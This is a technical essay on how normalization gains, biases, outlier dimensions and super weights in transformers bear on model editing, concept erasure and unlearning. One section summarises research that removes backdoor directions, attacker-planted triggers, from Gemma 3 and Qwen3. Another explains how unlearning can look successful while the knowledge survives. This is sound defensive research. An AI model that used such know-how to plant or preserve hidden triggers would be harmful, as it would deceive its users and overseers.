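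A parameter's influence also depends on the optimizer. The kernel above assumes plain gradient descent, where a parameter with a large gradient takes a large step. Malladi and colleagues show that Adam follows a different kernel early in training because it keeps only the sign of each gradient. The relevant ratio is then between the absolute gradients, |Σ e_k w_k| / Σ |e_k|. If every weight has size 0.02, this ratio can't exceed 0.02, even when weights and errors align perfectly. With Adam and one learning rate for all parameters, a gain therefore contributes at most about 2 percent as much as the weights it scales. A developer could cancel the difference by giving the gains a learning rate 50 times higher.

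Parameter count predicts fairly well what an ordinary Adam run will do, but it is less useful for judging what someone could achieve by deliberately changing the gains.

### What gradient measurements show

ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, estimated the Fisher information of each component of BERT-large by averaging squared gradients over its parameters. They did this before fine-tuning, on eight language-understanding tasks. The LayerNorm at the end of each layer had the highest average and the LayerNorm after attention had the second highest, both above every weight matrix.

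ValizadehAslani and Liang's BERT measurements confirm that norm parameters can have unusually large gradients, but they don't show whether the total influence of those parameters is large. In the Llama calculation, a gain has about 11.5 times the squared gradient of an average weight even in the unrelated case, where the gains' total contribution is negligible. A per-parameter ranking could therefore put norms first whether or not their total influence is large. Unlike Llama, BERT is post-norm, so its norm parameters act on the residual stream itself. Much of the measured effect in BERT also came from the norms' biases, which Llama lacks.

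The gradients of norm layers also track those of the rest of the model. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, studied how much gradients vary between training examples, which helps developers choose a batch size, the number of examples to process at once. The norm layers alone predicted this noise well for the whole transformer. The team used only these layers to plan a batch-size schedule that cut training time by 18 percent. The result makes sense because a gain's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the weights it scales. But predicting the noise doesn't show that norm layers cause it.

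Another way to score a parameter is to multiply it by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the parameter went to zero. The chain rule gives

$$\gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}$$

so by this measure one gain always scores exactly as much as its 28,672 weights combined, with positive and negative scores allowed to cancel. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves a general version for the parameters leading into and out of a unit in a network.

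Folding a gain into the weights doesn't change its score on this measure, but it does change the ratio of squared gradients. For a gain of 3 in front of weights of size 0.02, the maximum ratio is 11.5 divided by 9, or about 1.3. Folding makes the gain 1 and the weights 0.06, which raises the maximum to about 103. The model computes the same function in both cases, but gradient descent would train it differently.

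### Which changes to the gains the matrices can copy

In Llama, editing the matrices after a norm layer can have the same effect as any change to the layer's gains, except changing a gain from exactly zero. If a model uses the same table for its embeddings and output head, reproducing a change to the final norm this way would also require giving the output head its own copy of the table.

Low-rank adapters can't reproduce every such change. Changing n gains rescales n columns of a matrix, which generally needs an update of rank n. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that if the model begins unchanged, the rank of an adapter's update can be at most twice the adapter's own rank, whatever the starting point. A standard rank-8 adapter can therefore reproduce an arbitrary change to 8 gains, or to 16 with a different starting point, but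 not to all 4,096.

The equivalence also fails in models that normalize a block's output, such as Olmo 3 and Gemma 3. These models apply the gains after dividing by the vector's size, then add the result directly to the residual stream. Suppose all the gains in such a layer equal g. The block's output then has a root mean square of g however large the earlier weights are, so doubling the output matrix changes nothing. Doubling the gains doubles the block's contribution. With unequal gains, the matrix can alter the size somewhat by favoring certain coordinates, but it can't reproduce every change to the gains. Similarly, with QK-norm, enlarging the gains sharpens attention but enlarging the query matrix doesn't.

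An analysis that overlooks these output norms can be badly wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reconstructed the attention output of Olmo 3 7B Instruct from the contributions of individual heads. Without the norm, the reconstruction was 3.05 times the correct size. Multiplying each contribution by the gains and dividing by the vector's size for that token brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama-3.1 has no output norm, and its ratio was 1.0008 without any correction.

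### Removing a direction while ignoring the gains

Some edits remove a direction from the residual stream because it represents a concept or tendency. Such an edit can fail even when the matrices could, in principle, carry it out perfectly, because the developer finds the direction in the stream, while the matrices receive a version that the normalization gains have already rescaled.

Take a stream with two coordinates, a signal along r = (0.6, 0.8), and gains of 1 and 3. A developer who ignores the gains removes r from the input side of the next matrix:

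$$W' = W(I - rr^{T})$$

But the gains have already turned the signal into (0.6, 2.4), which has length 2.47. The edit removes the part along r, which has length 2.28, and leaves (−0.77, 0.58), which has length 0.96. So 39 percent of the signal's length still enters the matrix.

Folding first solves this. The developer merges the gains into W, removes r from the combined matrix, and then divides the gains back out:

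$$W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,(I - rr^{T})\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

Applied to (0.6, 2.4), this gives exactly zero. The gains themselves don't have to change. The developer only has to know what they are.

How much of the signal survives in a real model depends on how unequal the gains are, since equal gains would stretch every direction alike. If a direction is spread evenly over many coordinates and the gains have a standard deviation of 20 percent of their mean, about 20 percent of the signal's size would get through. Some gains differ by much more. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports gains up to roughly 82 in Gemma's final norm.

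That study also shows that applying the gains doesn't always help. Its emotion vectors were differences between average activations, and the researchers wanted to know which words each vector favored. After they applied the final norm to the vectors, "guilt" no longer appeared among the top five words for "guilty". A difference between averages isn't a normal state of the residual stream, so the large gains amplified parts of it that had little to do with the emotion. The study also notes that TransformerLens, a popular library for examining models, folds the final norm into the output head by default, so a researcher who folds it again would count the gains twice.

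Gains after a block cause the reverse problem. Suppose a developer has removed r from an output matrix, and the matrix now produces (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Output gains of 1 and 3 turn this into (0.8, −1.8), whose component along r has about half the vector's length.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used this kind of edit to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give a response chosen by an attacker. They found a direction for each backdoor and removed it from the attention and MLP output matrices while protecting directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Their equations add each block's output directly to the residual stream, but Gemma 3, one of the models they edited, normalizes that output first. If the code follows the equations, the normalization's gains may have reintroduced some of the backdoor direction.

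The edit still worked well. Across six attacks, triggered prompts produced the attacker's response an average of 99.5 percent of the time before the edit and 1.67 percent after it. In Qwen3, which has no output norm, the rate fell from 99.08 to 5.00 percent. A mistake in the geometry can evidently be harmless, perhaps because the edit covered 23 layers or because a weakened signal could no longer trigger the response.

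### Removing a direction while keeping the bias

Another kind of leftover occurs in models such as GPT-2, whose output matrices come with biases. The block's output is y = Wz + b, where z is the block's inner vector. Suppose a developer removes r from the output side of W but keeps the bias b = (2, 1). The matrix now contributes nothing along r for any input, but the bias contributes

$$r^{T}b = 0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 1 = 2.0$$

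Every token therefore still receives 2.0 units along the removed direction. Projecting the bias as well changes it to (0.8, −0.6) and brings the total along that direction to zero. In a related calculation, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) applies the same projection to the output matrix and its bias to remove the average of all coordinates, which LayerNorm discards anyway.

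Whether the leftover bias matters depends on the purpose of the edit. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a concept is erased from a model's internal vectors, meaning no linear classifier can detect it, exactly when the vectors have the same average for every value of the concept. To erase grammatical gender, for example, masculine and feminine words must have the same average vector. Adding a constant bias moves both averages equally, so it doesn't affect whether the erasure succeeds.

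The 2.0 units from the bias are a constant of this kind. They are the same for every token, so they contain no information about the input. The remainder in the gains example, however, grows and shrinks with the original signal, so a linear classifier could still use it to detect the concept.

Erasing a concept can still leave some of its effect on behavior. In activation steering, researchers change what a model does by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream. The vector carries no information about the prompt, but it might make the model refuse more often or sound more cheerful. A bias along r that remains after the edit could act as a permanent steering vector. This bias would predate the edit, so it wouldn't be a new problem, but part of the old tendency may remain on every input.

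The formula that Belrose and colleagues derive keeps the average deliberately:

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - A^{+}PA\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

A rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the deviation from the average vector 𝔼[X], because this is the smallest change that still erases the concept. Suppose that before the edit, the matrix in the bias example contributed an average of 3 units along r, making the average total 5. Removing r from the matrix alone leaves 2, the amount the bias happens to contribute. Removing r from the bias too leaves 0, and LEACE would leave 5. Any of these constants is acceptable if the goal is to make the concept undetectable, but a developer who wants to weaken a tendency has to test which constant has the right effect.

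LEACE's guarantee also has limits when the remaining signal isn't constant. It covers linear classifiers, but later layers of a transformer are nonlinear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still be useful for ranking when two groups have equal averages. For example, suppose one group always scores 0, and another scores 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a member of the second group outranks a member of the first 75 percent of the time.

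### How much could the gains store?

Parameter count is a better guide to storage than to influence. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate exactly. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the 266,240 gains of Llama-3.1-8B could hold about 532,000 bits, or 67 kilobytes, while the whole model could hold about 2 gigabytes.

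The 2-bit figure holds when the model sees each fact about 1,000 times, and it falls to 1 bit with 100 exposures. Other estimates are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits, and the upper figure would raise the gains' limit to 133 kilobytes. These bit estimates are averages over whole models, which consist almost entirely of matrices. None of these studies measured how much the gains can store. Their capacity is probably much lower, since a gain can only rescale a coordinate and must also keep serving its normal function.

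Even 67 kilobytes could hold roughly 8,600 invented biographies, at about 62 bits each, including the name. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits. At that density, 67 kilobytes could hold the content of around 780,000 words, or eight long books. That is far less than the research literature of a field like virology, so the gains can't plausibly hold a body of expert knowledge. But storage capacity alone doesn't rule out that they could hold a small forget set.

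Turning existing knowledge up or down takes much less information. Thinking Machines estimates that a reinforcement learning run with 10,000 math problems and 32 attempts at each supplied at most 320,000 bits, since each attempt gave the model about one bit of feedback. By the 2-bit rule, Llama has enough gains to store all of that, but this doesn't show that training them would have worked.

A theoretical result suggests how so few parameters could have a large effect. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves that a large network with random, frozen weights can reproduce any sufficiently small network exactly if training adjusts only its normalization layers. The proof covers simple ReLU networks, and the random network has to be larger than the one it reproduces by a factor of roughly the square root of the width. The gains can combine features that the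 random weights already provide, so they don't need to contain each of the smaller network's weights. Llama's weights are far from random, and after an incomplete removal they may still contain much of what the developer wanted to delete.

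## What breaks when norm parameters or outlier dimensions are switched off?

In some trained models, a handful of gains have a large effect. RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters, and setting 48 of them to zero leaves it almost unable to fill in a missing word. But the damage is general rather than limited to one ability, and it varies greatly with the model's design. Some of it disappears if the model trains for a while afterwards.

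### Zeroing the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa

Kovaleva and colleagues identified the outlier dimensions in six BERT-type models and set the gains and biases for those dimensions to zero in the norm at the end of each layer. In a post-norm model, this zeroes those coordinates in every layer's output. They then hid 15 percent of the tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles and measured the model's loss on the hidden tokens. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen ordinary dimensions and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws.

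| Model | Parameters zeroed | Loss, intact | Loss, random dimensions zeroed | Loss, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden token. RoBERTa's 1.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 7, and 7.85 to about 1 in 2,600. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the intact model and a copy with two random dimensions zeroed both correctly filled the blank after "critical" with "acclaim". The copy without its outlier dimensions put a comma there and garbled words that weren't hidden.

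Outlier parameters are large by definition, so their size alone might explain the damage. To test this in BERT-base, the team zeroed the 24 gain-bias pairs with the largest gains, wherever they were in the model, and then the 24 pairs with the largest biases. The loss rose to 2.74 in the first test and 3.42 in the second, compared with 4.53 for the outliers. Size therefore explains a good part of the effect, and zeroing the same coordinate in every layer seems to explain the rest. The comparison is imperfect because some outlier parameters are probably among the largest too. Zeroing the outliers in only the first or only the last layer had little effect, and the loss grew as the team included more layers.

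The damage extended to practical tasks. The team fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, then zeroed its two outliers. On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, the score fell by 44.1 points from 88.8. It fell by 32.3 points on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and by 27.9 on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Zeroing random pairs of dimensions lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on average. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task and found a similar drop on MNLI, from 84.5 to 58.4 percent.

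### Recovery through other weights

Zeroing the parameters before fine-tuning does much less damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the same 48 parameters and then fine-tuned BERT-base, it scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points below the intact model. They report an average shortfall of 1.1 points, although the figures in their table average about 1.5. On STS-B, the shortfall was 1.6 points, compared with 44.1 when the parameters were zeroed after fine-tuning.

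Most of this recovery must have come from other weights, which evidently adapted to the missing coordinates. STS-B has about 5,700 training examples, so four passes in batches of 64 take about 360 steps. At the team's learning rate of 0.00005, an Adam-type optimizer could raise a zeroed gain to only about 0.018 in that time, even if the setup allowed the gain to change. The result doesn't show that the model regained all of its general language ability, because, as the team points out, even a BERT with random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well.

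### A weaker effect in GPT-2

Each GPT-2 layer ends with an MLP matrix, so the team disabled a dimension by zeroing the weights and bias that produce it in every layer. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and an MLP inner width of 5,120, this zeroes about 184,000 weights and biases, compared with 24 norm parameters in BERT-base. Yet removing the most damaging dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2.

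Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is more robust because it is larger. The test was also weaker on GPT-2, because its attention blocks and embeddings could still write to the coordinate, while zeroing the norm parameters in BERT blanks it completely. GPT-2 does depend on its outliers, since its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose more than 300-fold when the team zeroed six dimensions at once.

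### Outliers and common words

Puccetti and colleagues found that the values of outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa correlated with how often a token appeared in the training data, far more than the values of random coordinates did. Without its outliers, BERT predicted common tokens too often and uncommon ones too rarely. Many BERT heads also concentrate their attention on punctuation and on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and this pattern vanished in the example the team plotted when they removed the outliers.

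To test whether token frequency causes outliers, they trained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator token only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common tokens replaced with rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

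The model trained with fewer common tokens barely depended on its outliers, which supports the frequency explanation, though the team cautions that part of the difference may be because this model was worse overall. The model with few separators fits the explanation less well. It saw only about a tenth as many of these very common tokens but depended on its outlier more. The team suggests this is because it had only one outlier.

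Whatever the cause, a signal about how common a token is or where attention should rest is useful for almost any text, so outlier dimensions are quite unlike the fact-specific directions that ROME looks for.

### Massive activations in large language models

Later work found outliers in much larger models. According to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), Dettmers and colleagues documented them in 2022 and showed that a model needs them to keep its quality when its numbers are stored less precisely. In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported a more extreme kind, called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as nearly constant, enormous values at fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on delimiters.

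In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that two coordinates of the first token exceed 1,000 in Qwen3-235B. One of these, coordinate 1423, is also unusually large on most other tokens. The team argues that such outliers matter mainly because the norm layer divides by them. In the earlier example of one coordinate of size 200 among 4,095 of size 1, RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to 0.30 and the outlier to 61.

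The gain then suppresses the outlier. In a 24-billion-parameter model that the team trained, most gains stayed near 1, but the one on the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004. Multiplying 61 by 0.004 gives 0.24, so the outlier coordinate's value is no longer unusual when it reaches the next block. But all the other coordinates are 3.3 times smaller than they would have been without the outlier.

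With these illustrative numbers, different ways of "switching off" the outlier have very different effects on what the next block receives:

| Change | Each ordinary coordinate | Outlier coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Set the outlier's gain to 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Set the outlier's gain to 1 | 0.30 | 61 |
| Set the outlier's activation to 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Zeroing gains and biases, which breaks BERT, should therefore do little in a pre-norm model of this kind. Zeroing the outlier activation more than triples the rest of the input, and resetting its gain to 1 leaves the outlier at full size.

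Unlearning can also change a gain as small as 0.004. A shift of 0.0006 would be lost to rounding at a gain of 1, but it changes a gain of 0.004 by 15 percent. Even so, the outlier's contribution in the example would only rise from 0.24 to 0.28.

### Can a model do without outliers?

To see whether models need this rescaling, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. An ordinary model reached a peak activation of about 6,000 and a final loss of 1.964. When they capped activations at 100, training failed. With a cap of 1,000, training finished with a slightly higher loss of 1.970. Replacing each norm layer with a function that treats every coordinate separately cut the peak to 73, but the loss rose to 2.216.

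Outliers were less necessary when the model had another way to rescale its activations. In GatedNorm, a small network computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the norm layer's output. Together with a similar gate in attention, it lowered the peak to 430 and the loss to 1.951. In the 24-billion-parameter model, the gain farthest from 1 was then 0.73 instead of 0.004.

Another design, PreAffine, adds a second set of gains before the normalizing step. One of these grew to 7.19, while the usual gain at the same coordinate fell to 0.06. The activations could be smaller because the new gains amplified the chosen coordinates just before normalization. PreAffine therefore moves part of the outlier into norm parameters, which many editing methods do not change.

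The learned softmax biases in gpt-oss have a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations on its real tokens, though some coordinates were still large throughout the text. By contrast, *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) found larger outliers in a newer design that also uses attention to mix the outputs of earlier layers.

Researchers still disagree about where outliers come from. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) cites theoretical work that attributes them to LayerNorm's centering and rescaling. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* instead cites a 2023 study by Elhage and colleagues, which ruled out LayerNorm as the reason some coordinates are special and pointed to Adam, because it scales each coordinate's steps separately. The learned gains don't seem to be required, since Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which outliers appeared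 without them.

### Super weights

In some models, a single weight can be as important as a whole outlier dimension. Yu and colleagues (2024) traced activation spikes back to individual "super weights" in the MLP output matrices, the same kind of matrix that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed these weights in five models and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent:

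| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the team zeroed the two largest MLP output weights and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but this test can't show that because they chose the weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for the weights that caused activation spikes. Zeroing Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weights was harmless even though they are bigger than OLMo-1B's super weights.

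Essential weights also aren't necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 top-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, its accuracy fell from 60.7 to 25 percent, while training 4,096 random weights in the MLP output matrices raised it to 64.2 percent. But OLMo-1B has only two confirmed super weights, so most of those 100 were probably large weights rather than super weights.

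### Removing the learned gains and biases

Singhal and Kim removed the gains and biases from the norm layers of 13 pretrained transformers and fine-tuned the models as classifiers. They kept the normalizing step, which is equivalent to setting the gains to 1 and the biases to 0. To measure memorization, they mislabeled some training examples and counted how many of the wrong labels each model learned to repeat. In most experiments, they mislabeled 1 percent of the examples. An appendix describes this as 1 percent of a single class, but the percentages reported for the emotion dataset fit 160 wrong labels, which is 1 percent of all 16,000 examples.

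With their norm parameters intact, the models memorized every wrong label. These are the results for BERT, which is post-norm, and GPT-Neo, which is pre-norm, on the task of naming the emotion in a short text:

| Model and setup | Test accuracy, before → after removal | Wrong labels still memorized | Correct label given instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2% wrong labels | 91.7% → 92.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% |
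| GPT-Neo, 2% wrong labels | 91.4% → 84.9% | 66.9% | 16.6% |
| BERT, answering by predicting the next token | 92.1% → 92.0% | 28.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-Neo, answering by predicting the next token | 91.7% → 85.6% | 51.3% | 19.4% |
| BERT, Muon optimizer | 92.0% → 92.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-Neo, Muon optimizer | 91.7% → 85.6% | 32.5% | 29.4% |

Singhal and Kim conclude that removing norm parameters suppresses memorization in post-norm models, while in pre-norm models it disrupts learning and memorization persists. The results broadly support this, but memorization also fell in GPT-Neo, a pre-norm model, in one case by two thirds. Unlike the post-norm models, GPT-Neo often replaced one wrong label with another and became less accurate in general. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was an exception among the post-norm models and kept memorizing.

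A more direct comparison is between RoBERTa and a pre-norm version of it, trained on the same tweets. The original lost a little accuracy and memorized less, while the pre-norm version could hardly learn the task, even on its training data.

To explain the contrast, Singhal and Kim compare how strongly the loss responds to changes in each norm layer's input for correctly and wrongly labeled examples. This measures the importance of the norm's input, not of its gains and biases. A simpler explanation may be that removing the gains and biases changes the model abruptly before fine-tuning begins. In a pre-norm model with a tiny gain on an outlier coordinate, resetting the gain to 1 would make that coordinate far larger in the next block's input. Researchers could test this explanation by first folding the gains into the matrices that follow, so that fine-tuning would start from an unchanged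 model.

Deleting the norm parameters looks like a poor way to remove memorized data from current pre-norm models such as Llama and Qwen, because it risks harming the model's general ability and may leave much of that data in place. The evidence comes from classifiers, and the pre-norm language models tested had at most about half a billion parameters. The results also don't show where an intact model stores its memorized labels, because the models learned those labels after their norm parameters had been removed. But GPT-Neo memorized a third to two thirds of the wrong labels without any norm gains or biases, so these parameters aren't essential for storing them.

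### Removing the division instead

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, ran the opposite experiment on GPT-2. They kept the gains and biases but made each norm layer divide every token's vector by the same fixed number, the average standard deviation at that point in the model, instead of by the vector's own standard deviation.

Doing this to every layer at once broke the model beyond repair. When the team changed one norm at a time and fine-tuned briefly after each change, all four sizes of GPT-2 survived. The whole process took between 300 steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest. This is the loss on a filtered set of general text:

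| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with its norms | Fine-tuned without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Longer fine-tuning didn't close the small gap. GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few sequences that the filter had excluded. These raised its average loss on the unfiltered text to 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's. The preprint concludes that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modeling. The evidence better supports the later workshop version (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025), which claims only that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance once training is over.

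The change also removed an outlier. The first token's vector grew to a length of about 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium, but stayed between about 300 and 500 without the division. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' account, because a large coordinate can't shrink the others if the divisor is fixed. The team also trained the models to keep vector lengths similar, but saw the same pattern without that extra objective.

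### Neurons that regulate confidence

The models without the division were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability over possible tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. The paper lists the original model's error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.

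A few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block are part of the explanation. Their output barely changes which token has the highest score, but it makes the residual stream longer. The final norm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores together. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent. If the norm halves the scores, the ranking stays the same but the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 percent, which makes the prediction less certain.

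Confidence neurons can't adjust the model's confidence this way when the divisor is fixed. Baroni and colleagues found the same top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after fixing the divisor. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the modified model. They suspect that other factors also contributed to the modified model's overconfidence, because the increase was so large.

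The norm layer's division has no learned parameters, so it can't store information about GPT-2's uncertainty. The neurons determine how much to lower the model's confidence, and the norm layer carries this out. A researcher who removed the division and saw GPT-2 become overconfident might wrongly conclude that the norm layer had stored that information.

### Necessary parts and stored behavior

A model can depend completely on a part that contains almost none of its knowledge. Without its three super weights, Llama-3-8B scores no better than chance on thousands of science questions, but those weights take up only 48 bits at 16-bit precision, so they can't contain the answers. Similarly, zeroing the 48 norm parameters in BERT and RoBERTa shows that the intact models need them to work, but not that the parameters hold any particular fact or tendency.

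There would be better evidence that a part holds a behavior if removing it damaged that behavior and little else. Kovaleva and colleagues' GLUE results seem to contain an example. Zeroing outlier 308 in BERT-base lowered the sentence similarity score by 23.4 points and the grammar score by only 2.2, while zeroing outlier 381 lowered sentence similarity by 4.4 and grammar by 22.2. Puccetti and colleagues found the same pattern, though with large differences between runs.

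Even so, these parameters probably don't store the two skills. Both outliers were present before BERT learned either task, and when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed them before fine-tuning, BERT learned both tasks almost as well as usual. The two outliers also matter most at different depths, 381 in the middle layers and 308 near the end, so each task may depend more on one part of the network.

A part may also matter even if removing it does no harm, because other parts may compensate. Removing one outlier dimension from GPT-2 did little damage, but removing six was disastrous. Switching off norm parameters therefore can't establish whether they help preserve a behavior after unlearning. A more informative test would be to copy the norm gains from a model that has the behavior into one that has lost it, and see whether the behavior returns.

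These results also suggest how unlearning could appear to succeed while all the knowledge remains in the model. If an edit happened to disable the three super weights in Llama-3-8B, the model would fail questions about the forget set, along with nearly everything else. Testing on the retain set would reveal the damage, but the forget-set score alone would look like successful removal. Restoring those three weights would make the knowledge accessible again.

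## How much can behavior change when only norms or biases are trained?

Training only a model's gains or biases can sometimes improve it nearly as much as training all its parameters. The effects are largest when the model already had most of the relevant ability, and several of the best-known results come from vectors that researchers added to a model rather than from its existing parameters. Training small components can therefore change behavior a lot, but this doesn't show that the model stores its behavior in them.

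### BatchNorm, BitFit and LayerNorm tuning

In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the BatchNorm gains and biases in image classifiers, leaving every other weight at its random starting value. BatchNorm normalizes each feature across a batch of images, then applies a gain and a bias to it. A 110-layer network trained this way classified 69.5 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes, compared with 93.3 percent when all 1.7 million parameters were trained.

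Accuracy rose with more features, reaching 82 percent in a network with 866 layers. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters reached only 56 percent. Between a quarter and a half of the gains ended up near zero, which switched those features off. A random network has no existing abilities to bring out, so training the gains and biases must have created a new one by selecting and combining features that happened to be useful.

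In pretrained language models, the gap to full training is much smaller. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only BERT's biases and a new classification layer. Trained this way, BERT-large averaged 84.2 on the GLUE validation sets, compared with 84.1 for full fine-tuning. On the hidden test sets it averaged 80.9, slightly below another team's 81.5.

BitFit did relatively better when there was less training data. It led by 1.3 points on the validation set of RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, but trailed by 2.1 on QQP, which has 364,000. The same crossover appeared on a question-answering task when the amount of training data was varied. The key biases didn't change at all in training, as expected if they are redundant.

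*Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) proposed training only LayerNorm's gains and biases. ValizadehAslani and Liang tested a version of this on BERT-large with 51,202 trainable parameters. That total matches one LayerNorm in each of the 24 layers (49,152 parameters) plus a two-class output layer (2,050). The table gives average GLUE scores on development data for the BERT models and CIFAR-10 accuracy for the image model.

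| Model and parameters trained | Share of model | Score | Full training | Same number of random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, BatchNorm | 0.48% | 69.5 | 93.3 | – |
| BERT-base, biases (Ben-Zaken and colleagues) | 0.09% | 82.4 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| BERT-large, biases (Ben-Zaken and colleagues) | 0.08% | 84.2 | 84.1 | – |
| BERT-large, biases (ValizadehAslani and Liang) | 0.082% | 84.2 | 85.5 | – |
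| BERT-large, LayerNorm (ValizadehAslani and Liang) | 0.015% | 83.7 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

ValizadehAslani and Liang found no significant difference between training LayerNorm and training all biases. But their test treated the scores as two unrelated groups, although each pair came from the same task. Training LayerNorm scored lower on seven of nine development measures and eight of nine test measures, so it was probably a little worse.

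Training randomly chosen parameters is an important control. With BERT-base completely frozen except for its classification layer, the average was 62.1. Training a random 0.09 percent of the parameters raised it to 78.5, about four fifths of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Biases are a better choice than random parameters, but training any of many small sets of parameters can change a pretrained model's behavior. Good results from training a set are therefore weak evidence that it held the relevant knowledge beforehand.

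### Norm gains in larger language models

Results from larger models are less consistent. In *Tuning LayerNorm in Attention*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2023) adapted Vicuna and Llama 2 models to work with images. Their main method trained the norms, the word embeddings, the output head and a connector that feeds image features to the language model, together 2.5 to 3.8 percent of the parameters. A simpler version trained only the norms, 0.003 to 0.004 percent of the parameters, after an earlier stage had trained the connector.

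| Model | Image captions, full training | Image captions, norms only | Visual perception, full training | Visual perception, norms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 67.5 | 79.8 | 625 | 721 |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.1 | 65.1 | 661 | 543 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66.3 | 60.0 | 805 | 372 |
| Llama-2-13B | 73.9 | 68.3 | 402 | 403 |
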